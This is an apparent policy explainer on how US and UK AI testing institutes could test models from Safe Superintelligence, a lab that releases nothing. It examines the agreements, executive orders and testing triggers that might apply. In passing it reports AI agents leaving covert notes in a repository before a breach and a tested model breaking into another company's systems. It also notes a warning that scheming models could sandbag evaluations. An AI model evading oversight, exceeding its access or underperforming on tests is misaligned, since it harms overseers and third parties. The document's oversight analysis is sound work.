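# How government AI testing institutes could get access to a lab that releases nothing

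## The testing institutes and the lab that plans no release

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The two best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both see new models because developers agree to show them, usually in the weeks before a model goes on sale. This works tolerably well for companies that sell models but leaves a gap for a company that sells nothing. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. Its founders set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, before releasing any product.

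### CAISI and AISI

The UK government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute to mark a closer focus on crime and national security. The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute in the same week as the summit and housed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025.

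The American center's name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name does not indicate what the center tests. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which some experts find more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The testing agreements of May 2026 use the older abbreviation, CAISI, which remains more familiar.

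Both institutes test whether models could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, and both try to get around the safeguards that developers build in to stop a model from helping. AISI also studies whether models could escape human control. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This matters because when a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that the refusal works but very little about what a thief could do after removing it.

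The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller than Britain's AISI, although the United States has most of the leading labs. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. AISI has counted more than 100 technical staff since 2025, while Burke calls the American center "tiny" and reports departures from it.

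CAISI has also lost two directors this year. The first arrived in April 2026 and was out within days. The replacement resigned after a few months (Chris Fall held the post in May), and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two unnamed former officials told Burke that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the claim is unconfirmed.

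Critics of CAISI's link to the White House fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being nearer the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A secretive lab asked to give CAISI access in late 2026 will probably want to know who in the government will read the results, which is not very clear at the moment.

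### From training run to release

A hypothetical lab starts training a model in January. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Every week the lab saves a copy of the current model, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint from early March may already be good at finding security holes in software, although training does not end until April.

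In May the lab's engineers start using the finished model to write code and plan experiments for its successor, and automated systems inside the company use it too. All of this is internal use. In June a team of testers evaluates the model by giving it 100 hacking problems and counting how many it solves. The testers do not need the weights, because they can send the problems over a connection to the lab's own computers and read the responses. In August ten partner companies get access, and in September the public does.

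Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, whether the public or chosen partners, so this model's release falls in August, not September. Letting an institute's testers evaluate a model does not count as a release.

If a lab plans no release, the events of August and September never happen. The model still exists, the engineers still rely on it every day, and a foreign intelligence service may still want to steal the weights. The lab can remain at the May stage for as long as its money lasts.

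### Why testing follows the release calendar

Governments started with companies that were already launching products. Burke recounts that under President Biden, the leading developers volunteered to share details of their models with the new American institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. The present agreements take a similar approach. NIST says they enable the government to evaluate models before and after they become publicly available, and names CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing "commercial AI systems". A model that nobody sells does not clearly count as a commercial system, and whether an agreement covers it depends on that agreement's wording.

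Scheduling tests around a model's release made sense because much of the early worry was about strangers misusing the model, which they cannot do without access to it. An institute also learns from a planned launch that a model exists and is ready to test, which it otherwise has no way of knowing. The company has a reason to cooperate at that point, since customers are waiting and an awkward finding is less damaging before the launch than after it.

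OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through this process in the summer of 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what it could do. The model launched publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their cyber capabilities. In each case officials could ask for a smaller audience because the company wanted a bigger one. Strictly speaking, the GPT-5.6 assessment still came after release, since the trusted partners were outsiders and already had the model.

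If a company plans no release, officials have nothing of this kind to withhold from it. Its models can still do harm, because thieves can copy the weights, and a model that runs experiments for the company can misbehave inside its network or break out of it. By September 2026, reports of AI systems evading their developers' control were alarming enough that Trump called the big developers to the White House.

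### What SSI's founders set out to do

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. Its one-page founding statement describes a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product" and promises freedom from "management overhead or product cycles". The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, with a business model meant to insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. The statement does not promise outside testing or mention governments.

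Sutskever said in interviews at the time that SSI would release no products on the way to superintelligence. He also said that by "safe" the company meant something like nuclear safety, as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety" (both remarks are in GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*). Someone who takes the nuclear comparison seriously might expect inspectors, but nothing public suggests that SSI's founders drew that conclusion.

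SSI calls itself an American company, but it has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, which puts part of the lab under a second government. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders chose these locations to recruit the best people. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever became chief executive, with Levy as president.

SSI is small in people and large in money. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) counts about 50 employees and three funding rounds:

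| Date | Amount raised | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 (from Nvidia) | $5 billion | not disclosed |

The $8 billion total is about 800 times CAISI's annual funding. Other counts are slightly lower. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at more than $7 billion. The Nvidia figure is the least certain of the three, because the companies' joint announcement gave no sum. A source told Reuters that Alphabet is also an investor (*Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*). That is slightly odd, since Alphabet's own lab, Google DeepMind, has a testing agreement with CAISI.

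SSI has only fifty people and $8 billion, but its resources for research may be closer to those of bigger companies than these figures suggest. Sutskever made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, when SSI had raised only $3 billion. He said that bigger companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers, and that they need engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on products, which leaves them with much less for research. Patel objected that OpenAI alone seemed to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, and Sutskever replied that this money was spread over many lines of work. His argument is self-interested, and outsiders cannot check it. But having no products does leave more computing power for research, so nobody should assume that a lab lacks a strong model because it hasn't released one.

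### What Sutskever said about gradual release

In the same interview, Patel asked whether the plan was still to go straight for superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." He saw merit in avoiding the market "rat race," where companies face difficult trade-offs, and coming out only when ready. But he said the plan might change if superintelligence took so long that waiting became impractical. He also saw real value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it, because watching an AI work conveys far more than reading an essay about one.

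He went further when Patel argued for letting society adjust in steps. He said that SSI would release gradually even on the straight-shot plan, and that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan." The open question was what to release first. He also described superintelligence as closer to a very able 15-year-old than a finished expert, a system that would learn each job after being sent out to do it. Later he said that he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this change might affect the company's plans.

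These remarks do soften Sutskever's position, as people often say, but they help a testing institute less than they seem to. On the straight-shot version, even a gradual release would start only once the lab believes it has superintelligence. Testing in the weeks before that release would come after years of internal use. If Sutskever instead decides to show weaker systems along the way, SSI would become more like other labs, and the ordinary arrangements could apply to it. He left both possibilities open and was tentative even about having changed his mind.

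FutureSearch's timeline places the interview in July 2026, but Patel published it in November 2025, eight months before the joint announcement by NVIDIA (2026) and SSI on 27 July. That announcement is the latest official description of SSI, and it again describes the company as a straight-shot lab with one goal and one product.

### Whether SSI has released anything

SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). No report of a release has surfaced since. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, put the chance of any public release or announcement before the end of the year at 5%.

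For a few weeks in August, SSI seemed close to releasing its first model, but the month ended without a launch. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch the model that month. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, posted that he had just gained access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 thought the clues pointed to Sutskever, and noted that an investor might well get early access (*Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026).

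The claim that SSI has already given a few people access to a model is harder to dismiss. In Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), Assaf Gilead reported that some AI experts believed the company had launched its model secretly and that people close to Sutskever were testing it. A University of Toronto researcher also described trying a model from an anonymous company that keeps a low profile. None of these people has tied the model to SSI on the record, and rumors about a secretive company start easily. But if the claim is true, SSI has released a model in the sense that matters here, because chosen outsiders have used it, and there is no sign that a government has. That would leave a testing institute in a worse position than if SSI had released nothing.

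No agreement between SSI and either institute is publicly known. CAISI's May 2026 announcement covered Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and referred to partnerships announced earlier, but it did not mention SSI. SSI also did not sign the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), the voluntary accord that came out of the White House meeting in September. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signers promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

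A lab's absence from a press release is weak evidence that it has no testing agreement. A lab that publishes nothing else might not publish an agreement, and an institute that has stopped publishing its reports might not announce one.

It is not publicly known whether SSI has a trained model that an institute would want to test, what such a model can do, whether staff already use it in their daily work, or how well the company protects the weights. Nvidia got what the two companies called "rare access" to the research before it invested, but it has not described what it saw. It is also unknown whether CAISI or AISI has ever asked SSI for access. Without evidence that one of them did, it would be unfair to say that SSI has refused.

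### The same gap at the large labs

SSI is the extreme case, but the large labs have unreleased models too. NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations in May included some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". Some of these may have been waiting for a launch, while others may never be released. FutureSearch mentions Anthropic's Mythos as a model whose abilities became known through leaks and expert assessment while it was still unreleased. Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have working relationships with the institutes from earlier launches, so officials know whom to contact, but they still may not have a release date. When a lab sells the model it finished in spring while its own staff use a stronger one from the autumn, the stronger model has no more of a release date than anything at SSI.

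## Checking whether existing agreements cover an unreleased model

An official who wants to see an unreleased model should first check whether its developer has already promised to show it. Since 2023, AI companies have made a number of voluntary promises to the American and British governments, mostly with product launches in mind. For each promise, the official should check what event starts the duty (the trigger), which companies have signed, and what happens to a company that refuses. SSI is not on any public list of signatories, so it very likely has made no such promise. The wording still matters because the large labs have signed and keep unreleased models of their own, and because an institute would probably show these documents to SSI if the company ever agreed to talk.

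### The CAISI agreements

CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company "prior to and following their public release".

Suppose one of these companies has a model that its staff use every day but that it does not intend to sell. The company's lawyer could argue that "prior to" assumes a planned release, so the duty has not begun. An official could answer that every unreleased model is in the period before release, since companies change their minds. The lawyer probably has the stronger argument, because a memorandum meant to cover every model a company trains would hardly need to mention release. The word "public" narrows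 the duty further. If ten partner companies get the model in August and everyone else gets it in September, the institute could receive it after the partners and still have access "prior to" the public release.

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also schedule work before and after a model's public release. But NIST's announcement mentions "targeted research" without tying it to a release. Under that heading, a company could propose that CAISI study a model it uses only internally, but it could choose not to.

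NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 wording for Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore be out of date, although the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still quoted it in July. Outsiders know these agreements mainly through press releases, so an official relying on an agreement should get the current text before writing to the company.

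CAISI's more than 40 evaluations include some of unreleased models, which is the best evidence that a model can be tested before launch. The evidence is thin because the total appears to include tests done both before and after launch, and NIST gave no figure for the unreleased models and named no companies. Still, CAISI can truthfully tell SSI that it has tested unreleased models.

If a lab signs an agreement, evaluators from across government can take part in the testing alongside CAISI's own staff. The TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes from national security specialists at several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow for testing in classified environments. NIST mentions no penalty for a company that declines to sign or stops cooperating, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier company.

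### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defense of government computer networks, but section 3 sets up a way for the government to see models early. One clause in that section suits a lab with no launch date, but the clause directly below it does not.

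Section 3 begins by assigning the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but CAISI itself is not mentioned, so an official there who wants to use section 3 will need help from someone at the NSA.

Under clause (a), these agencies devise a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A model can qualify without being released. But only hacking ability counts, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at breaking into networks would not qualify.

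Lawyers at Ropes & Gray have pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the criteria, because the criteria are secret. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. A secretive lab might also find such a center easier to deal with than an intelligence agency.

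Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" do certain things. That wording makes those things optional for developers and gives the government no basis for requiring them.

Clause (b)(i) lets developers ask the government whether models "under development" count as covered frontier models, and it does not mention release. The hypothetical lab that saved a promising checkpoint in March could have asked about it that month, and SSI could ask today. No other published American text comes as close to giving the government an early look at a lab like SSI.

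It has drawbacks, though. The developer has to start the conversation. The result is a designation, and the order leaves open whether officials would run the model themselves or rely on the company's own results to decide on it. The developer may also not want the designation. Section 2 directs CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A lab that wants to be left alone until it has built superintelligence has little reason to ask whether its model is covered if a yes could lead hospitals to request access.

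Under clause (b)(ii), developers may give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days before they plan to release" it to "other trusted partners". Suppose the hypothetical lab plans to give its ten partner companies access on 15 August. The government could get access under this clause on 16 July at the earliest, when the lab's engineers would already have been using the model since May. If the lab had no partners, there would be no release date to count back from, so the clause would not provide for any government access.

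A lab could still volunteer access. But the order's provisions for confidentiality, cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and protection of intellectual property are in clause (b)(ii), and a lab acting outside that clause would have to negotiate these protections itself. It might have to anyway, since Ropes & Gray's lawyers observe that the details remain open. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a lab whose secrets leaked could not sue based on the order alone.

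Clause (b)(iii) lets the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, which is of no interest to a lab that wants none.

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development, publication, release or distribution of models. Because that list includes development, officials cannot use section 3 to make a lab seek approval for a training run. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves intact any powers Congress has given agencies in other laws.

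Three days after the order, Trump issued the related National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. That work does not depend on a release either, but a lab can apparently decline to take part.

A developer that ignores the order therefore faces no formal penalty, and the Congressional Research Service lists refusals by major developers among the order's possible coverage gaps. Ropes & Gray's lawyers expect informal pressure on companies that don't take part when their peers do. Adam Conner goes further in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calling the arrangement voluntary "in name only". His main evidence is timing. The Commerce Department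 used export controls to impose the restrictions on Anthropic's models only ten days after the order. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later, and the wider launch came only after the administration reportedly approved it.

The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but the sequence is fairly persuasive about companies with something to launch. It carries over badly to SSI, which has no customers to lose and no launch to delay. (SSI's Tel Aviv office is another matter, because export controls apply to what crosses a border.)

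### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. On 4 August the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration has not published the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text of the US AI evaluation framework. In September it received 132 pages, which revealed very little. Marcus (2026) posted the first page as a sample in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information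 on AI Testing Framework*. A coalition of groups from the left and the right also wants the text published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

Anyone outside that circle has to rely on what people at the briefing have told reporters. The fullest account is by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models are exempt. SSI's model, if it has one, is presumably closed-source. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined the other two terms. Even a clear definition would be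 somewhat circular for a hidden model, since officials would have to test the model to learn whether it was advanced enough to test.

The reported timing suits an unreleased model even less than the order does. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials reportedly told them to submit it as close to launch-ready as possible rather than as an early checkpoint. This is hard to reconcile with the words "under development" in clause (b)(i). A lab that releases nothing has no launch-ready model to submit, so on this account the framework doesn't cover it, unless there is a separate channel for early questions that nobody has described to reporters.

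OpenAI's experience this year suggests that officials who wait until a model is nearly ready to launch can miss problems that start during internal testing. OpenAI's security researchers traced the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, back to early May, when agents working on an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

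While the government reviews a model, the company is reportedly to keep it in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use of it. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. But the restriction lasts only as long as the review, and it most affects a lab whose staff are its only users. A month without their best model could delay much of SSI's research, which gives the company another reason not to take part.

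### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also goes by the name "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. It is a one-page document. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) sets out its four steps, which ask each company to do the following:

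- Run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- Have an internal team make sure that the controls work as intended.
- Bring in an external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing independently.
- Give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

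Training comes before any release, so the duty starts early enough to cover a model that is never released. In that respect the accord is better than the CAISI agreements. But none of its four steps gives a government tester access to the model. The outside auditor works with the company and checks whether its monitoring works properly, not whether the model can help someone make a weapon. A company could perhaps ask CAISI to act as its evaluator, but the accord does not require it to.

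A signatory that broke its word would face little more than embarrassment. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles, and Trump expected the companies to police one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump has also considered a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not suggest who might sit on it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is sympathetic to the accord but thinks it leaves questions in frontier AI governance unanswered.

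SSI did not sign, but Nvidia and Google did, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is reportedly an SSI investor. Their signatures do not bind the companies they invest in, but either could in principle make an outside audit a condition of its next investment.

### AISI's agreements and the Seoul commitments

The British institute's access is based on looser documents. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed in broad terms that states should take part in testing new models before and after deployment. The British government has since published memoranda of understanding with several companies, including Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are voluntary and general, covering subjects such as public services and investment as well as security. Their provisions on AISI concern sharing technical information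 and doing joint research.

None of the three memoranda names an event that obliges the company to show AISI a model, and AISI has not published the detailed terms on which it tests. Google DeepMind has said its partnership includes access to its proprietary models for joint research, which need not wait for a launch. A lab without a launch date could therefore sign such a memorandum without difficulty over the wording, but it could also go for years without showing AISI anything and without missing a deadline.

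In practice the companies do cooperate. Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, with important safeguards switched off. When the American institute, now CAISI, signed its 2024 memoranda, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, so a model shown to one institute may in effect reach the other. An American lab like SSI would expect to hear from CAISI first.

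Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few others joined later. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

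On paper, this trigger covers SSI's situation very well, since a lab that trains a model and never releases it still has to assess the risks, but the company does the assessing itself. Signatories should take account of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, and share with those governments details too sensitive to publish, but again only as appropriate. That could give officials documents to read, but it doesn't give them a right to run tests. A company that ignores the commitments faces no penalty beyond criticism.

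SSI launched a month after the Seoul summit, so it could not have signed the commitments there, and there has been no report of it joining since. An institute might reasonably start by asking it to join, since the commitments do not require a product or a launch date and are less demanding than the other documents.

### Whether showing a model to an investor counts as release

Several of these triggers depend on the word "release". Each document's wording determines whether a duty starts when a company that sells nothing hosts a visit like Nvidia's or a trial like the one an SSI investor boasted of in August.

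The 2024 CAISI memoranda almost certainly don't cover an unreleased model, because the release has to be public. The May 2026 agreements use the phrase "publicly available", which leads to the same answer. Executive Order 14409 is harder to interpret because its 30-day period starts with release to "other trusted partners", and Liu complains for the Federation of American Scientists that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. On a broad reading, a trusted partner is anyone the lab trusts, including an investor. But clause (b)(iii) has the government help choose the partners, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an investor trying out a chatbot doesn't fit that description. This narrower reading seems more natural, and under it a lab could let any number of investors use its model without starting the 30 days.

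An institute doesn't have to accept so narrow a view when it decides for itself whether a lab has released something. It could sensibly count a model as released once someone outside the company can use it. If SSI's staff type the questions while an investor watches, the investor learns that the model is good but can't use it, and calling this a release would be a stretch. Giving the investor an account is a release, even if it is to one person for one afternoon, because the investor can then use the model for anything its safeguards allow. Storing the weights on computers rented from a cloud company is not a release so long as the cloud company can't use the model, though it does create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

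None of the agreements described here would count an outside tester's access to a model as a release, but that access can lead to harm. In an incident disclosed in August, Irregular, a company testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model, mistakenly gave the model access to the internet, and the model then broke into another company's systems.

For this reason, an official writing to SSI should not ask only whether it plans a release, since the company can truthfully answer no. The official should ask who outside the company has used any of its models, since when, and on what terms. An honest answer would settle the August rumors and might show that the lab does have a release date.

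The table sets the documents side by side. "Signatories" means companies known to have agreed.

| Instrument | Trigger | Signatories | Effect on a lab that releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI memoranda, August 2024 (since renegotiated) | Public release of a major new model; access before and after | Anthropic, OpenAI | None on a non-signatory; arguable for a signatory's internal models |
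| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Public availability; research has no stated date | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | None on a non-signatory; a willing signatory could offer an internal model for research |
| Executive Order 14409, clause (b)(i) | The developer's own request about a model under development | None needed | Usable at any time, but yields a designation and perhaps no access |
| Executive Order 14409, clause (b)(ii) | Up to 30 days before planned release to other trusted partners | None needed | The clock never starts |
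| Framework of August 2026 (unpublished) | Reportedly, a nearly launch-ready model up to 30 days before release | No public list; companies at the 4 August meeting agreed | None, if the reports are right |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Training and deployment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Would cover internal models if the lab signed, but lets in an auditor and no government tester |
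| UK memoranda, 2025 | No stated event | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | None without a memorandum of its own |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The whole life of a model, including training "as appropriate" | Sixteen companies at first, a few more later | Would require risk assessments if the lab joined, but no access for testers |

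## Choosing a trigger other than release

An official who wants access to a lab like SSI has to propose a trigger other than release. It should be an event that happens even at a lab with no customers, and the official needs a way to learn when it happens. Governments, developers and researchers have so far proposed six triggers: a total amount of training computation, growth in effective compute, a capability milestone, first internal use, a calendar date and a serious incident.

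### Total training computation

Regulators have often used the total number of additions and multiplications needed to train a model to decide which models deserve attention. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 set its threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the EU AI Act uses 10^25.

Suppose each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running continuously for 90 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million. SSI could afford dozens of such runs, so lack of money would not keep it below the 10^26 threshold.

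The lab counts the operations from its own records of how many chips ran and for how long. Outsiders can make a rough estimate, because a chip supplier or cloud company knows how many chips it provided. The trigger also comes early. If the hypothetical lab trains at a steady pace from January to the end of April and reaches 2×10^26 operations, it passes 10^26 around 1 March, two months before its engineers start using the model.

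A computation threshold goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3×10^25 next year. A lab can also stay under the threshold deliberately, for example by training a smaller model on a larger one's output, or by splitting the work into runs that it counts separately. A lab might also stay under it without trying. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that the field was returning to an "age of research", in which new ideas would matter more than scale. If SSI has found such an idea, its most dangerous model might not be the one that took the most computation to train.

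A model also crosses a fixed total only once, so the total is more useful for choosing which labs to approach than for deciding when to return for more tests.

### Growth in effective compute since the last test

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that doubling efficiency counts as doubling the computation. A trigger can be based on how much effective compute has risen since an institute last tested the lab's models, rather than on the absolute amount. Developers invented this approach for their own use. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy called for a new assessment at a 4-fold rise, and OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, used a 2-fold rise.

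Suppose a lab's computation grows 10-fold in a year and its algorithms improve 3-fold, so its effective compute grows 30-fold. The 3-fold figure is an assumption, and nobody outside SSI knows either figure for SSI. At that growth rate, testing at every 4-fold rise in effective compute would mean about 2.5 tests a year (log 30 ÷ log 4). The table shows how the number of tests changes with the assumptions.

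| Growth in one year | Effective compute | Tests at every 4-fold rise | Tests at every 2-fold rise | Tests with a release trigger, if nothing is released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 10-fold, algorithms 3-fold | 30-fold | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Computation 10-fold, algorithms 1.5-fold | 15-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Computation unchanged, algorithms 3-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

In the first row, an institute would visit about every five months under the 4-fold rule and every two and a half months under the 2-fold rule. The third row describes a lab that buys no new chips and improves only through better ideas. This rule would still trigger a test about once a year, whereas a rule based on chips alone would miss the lab.

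The algorithm figure is the weak point because only the lab can measure it. The lab has to run experiments to find how much less computation its new methods need to reach the same result as the old ones, and people can reasonably disagree about which result to use. A lab that wanted fewer visits could pick the comparison that gave the smallest gain. But as the second row shows, reporting half the true improvement would remove only one test a year under the 2-fold rule and half a test under the 4-fold rule.

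The rule also needs a starting point. SSI has no known earlier test, so an institute would first have to test whatever SSI has now.

### Capability milestones

A capability milestone is a level of measured ability set in advance, such as solving 60 of the 100 hacking problems in the hypothetical lab's evaluation. It is the most direct trigger because officials care about what a model can do, and computation is only a rough guide to that.

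Anthropic's safety policy lists capability thresholds that call for stronger protections, and it covers both the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Executive Order 14409 also uses a threshold, a classified one for cyber capabilities. Under the order's Federal Register text, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organization Apollo Research, recommends "if-then" policies, under which a company matches its tests and safeguards to thresholds so that evaluators can spend their time on the riskiest systems.

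Milestones are circular in the same way as the August framework, since only testing can show that a model has passed one. At a secretive lab, only the lab can do that testing, and it may test rarely or badly. If its staff give the model one attempt at each problem and no tools, they can honestly report a low score for a model that would do much better in a thief's hands. Stix and colleagues also warn that a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could deliberately do badly on tests for weapons-related abilities.

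Setting the milestone well below the level that worries officials leaves room for these errors but causes more false alarms. The milestone still covers only the abilities that somebody thought to measure.

### Why a checkpoint is hard to pin down

All of this assumes that there is a definite model to test. An institute could in principle test the hypothetical lab's March checkpoint, which is a fixed set of weights. But after the main training run, labs usually keep training a model to follow instructions, solve harder problems and use tools. Letting it browse the web, run code or spend more time and computation on each answer can also make it much more capable without changing its weights.

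Customers want a product that behaves the same way next week, which pushes a company toward numbered versions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal systems lack this pressure. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then adjusts it every day in February, training it further and connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be substantially different, although no single change looked important. A company can also turn one assessed system into several, each adapted to a different job.

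A model that keeps learning while it works, like the superintelligence Sutskever described to Patel, would have no final checkpoint because its training would never finish. If a lab trained such a model continuously on 5,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier, it would take about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations.

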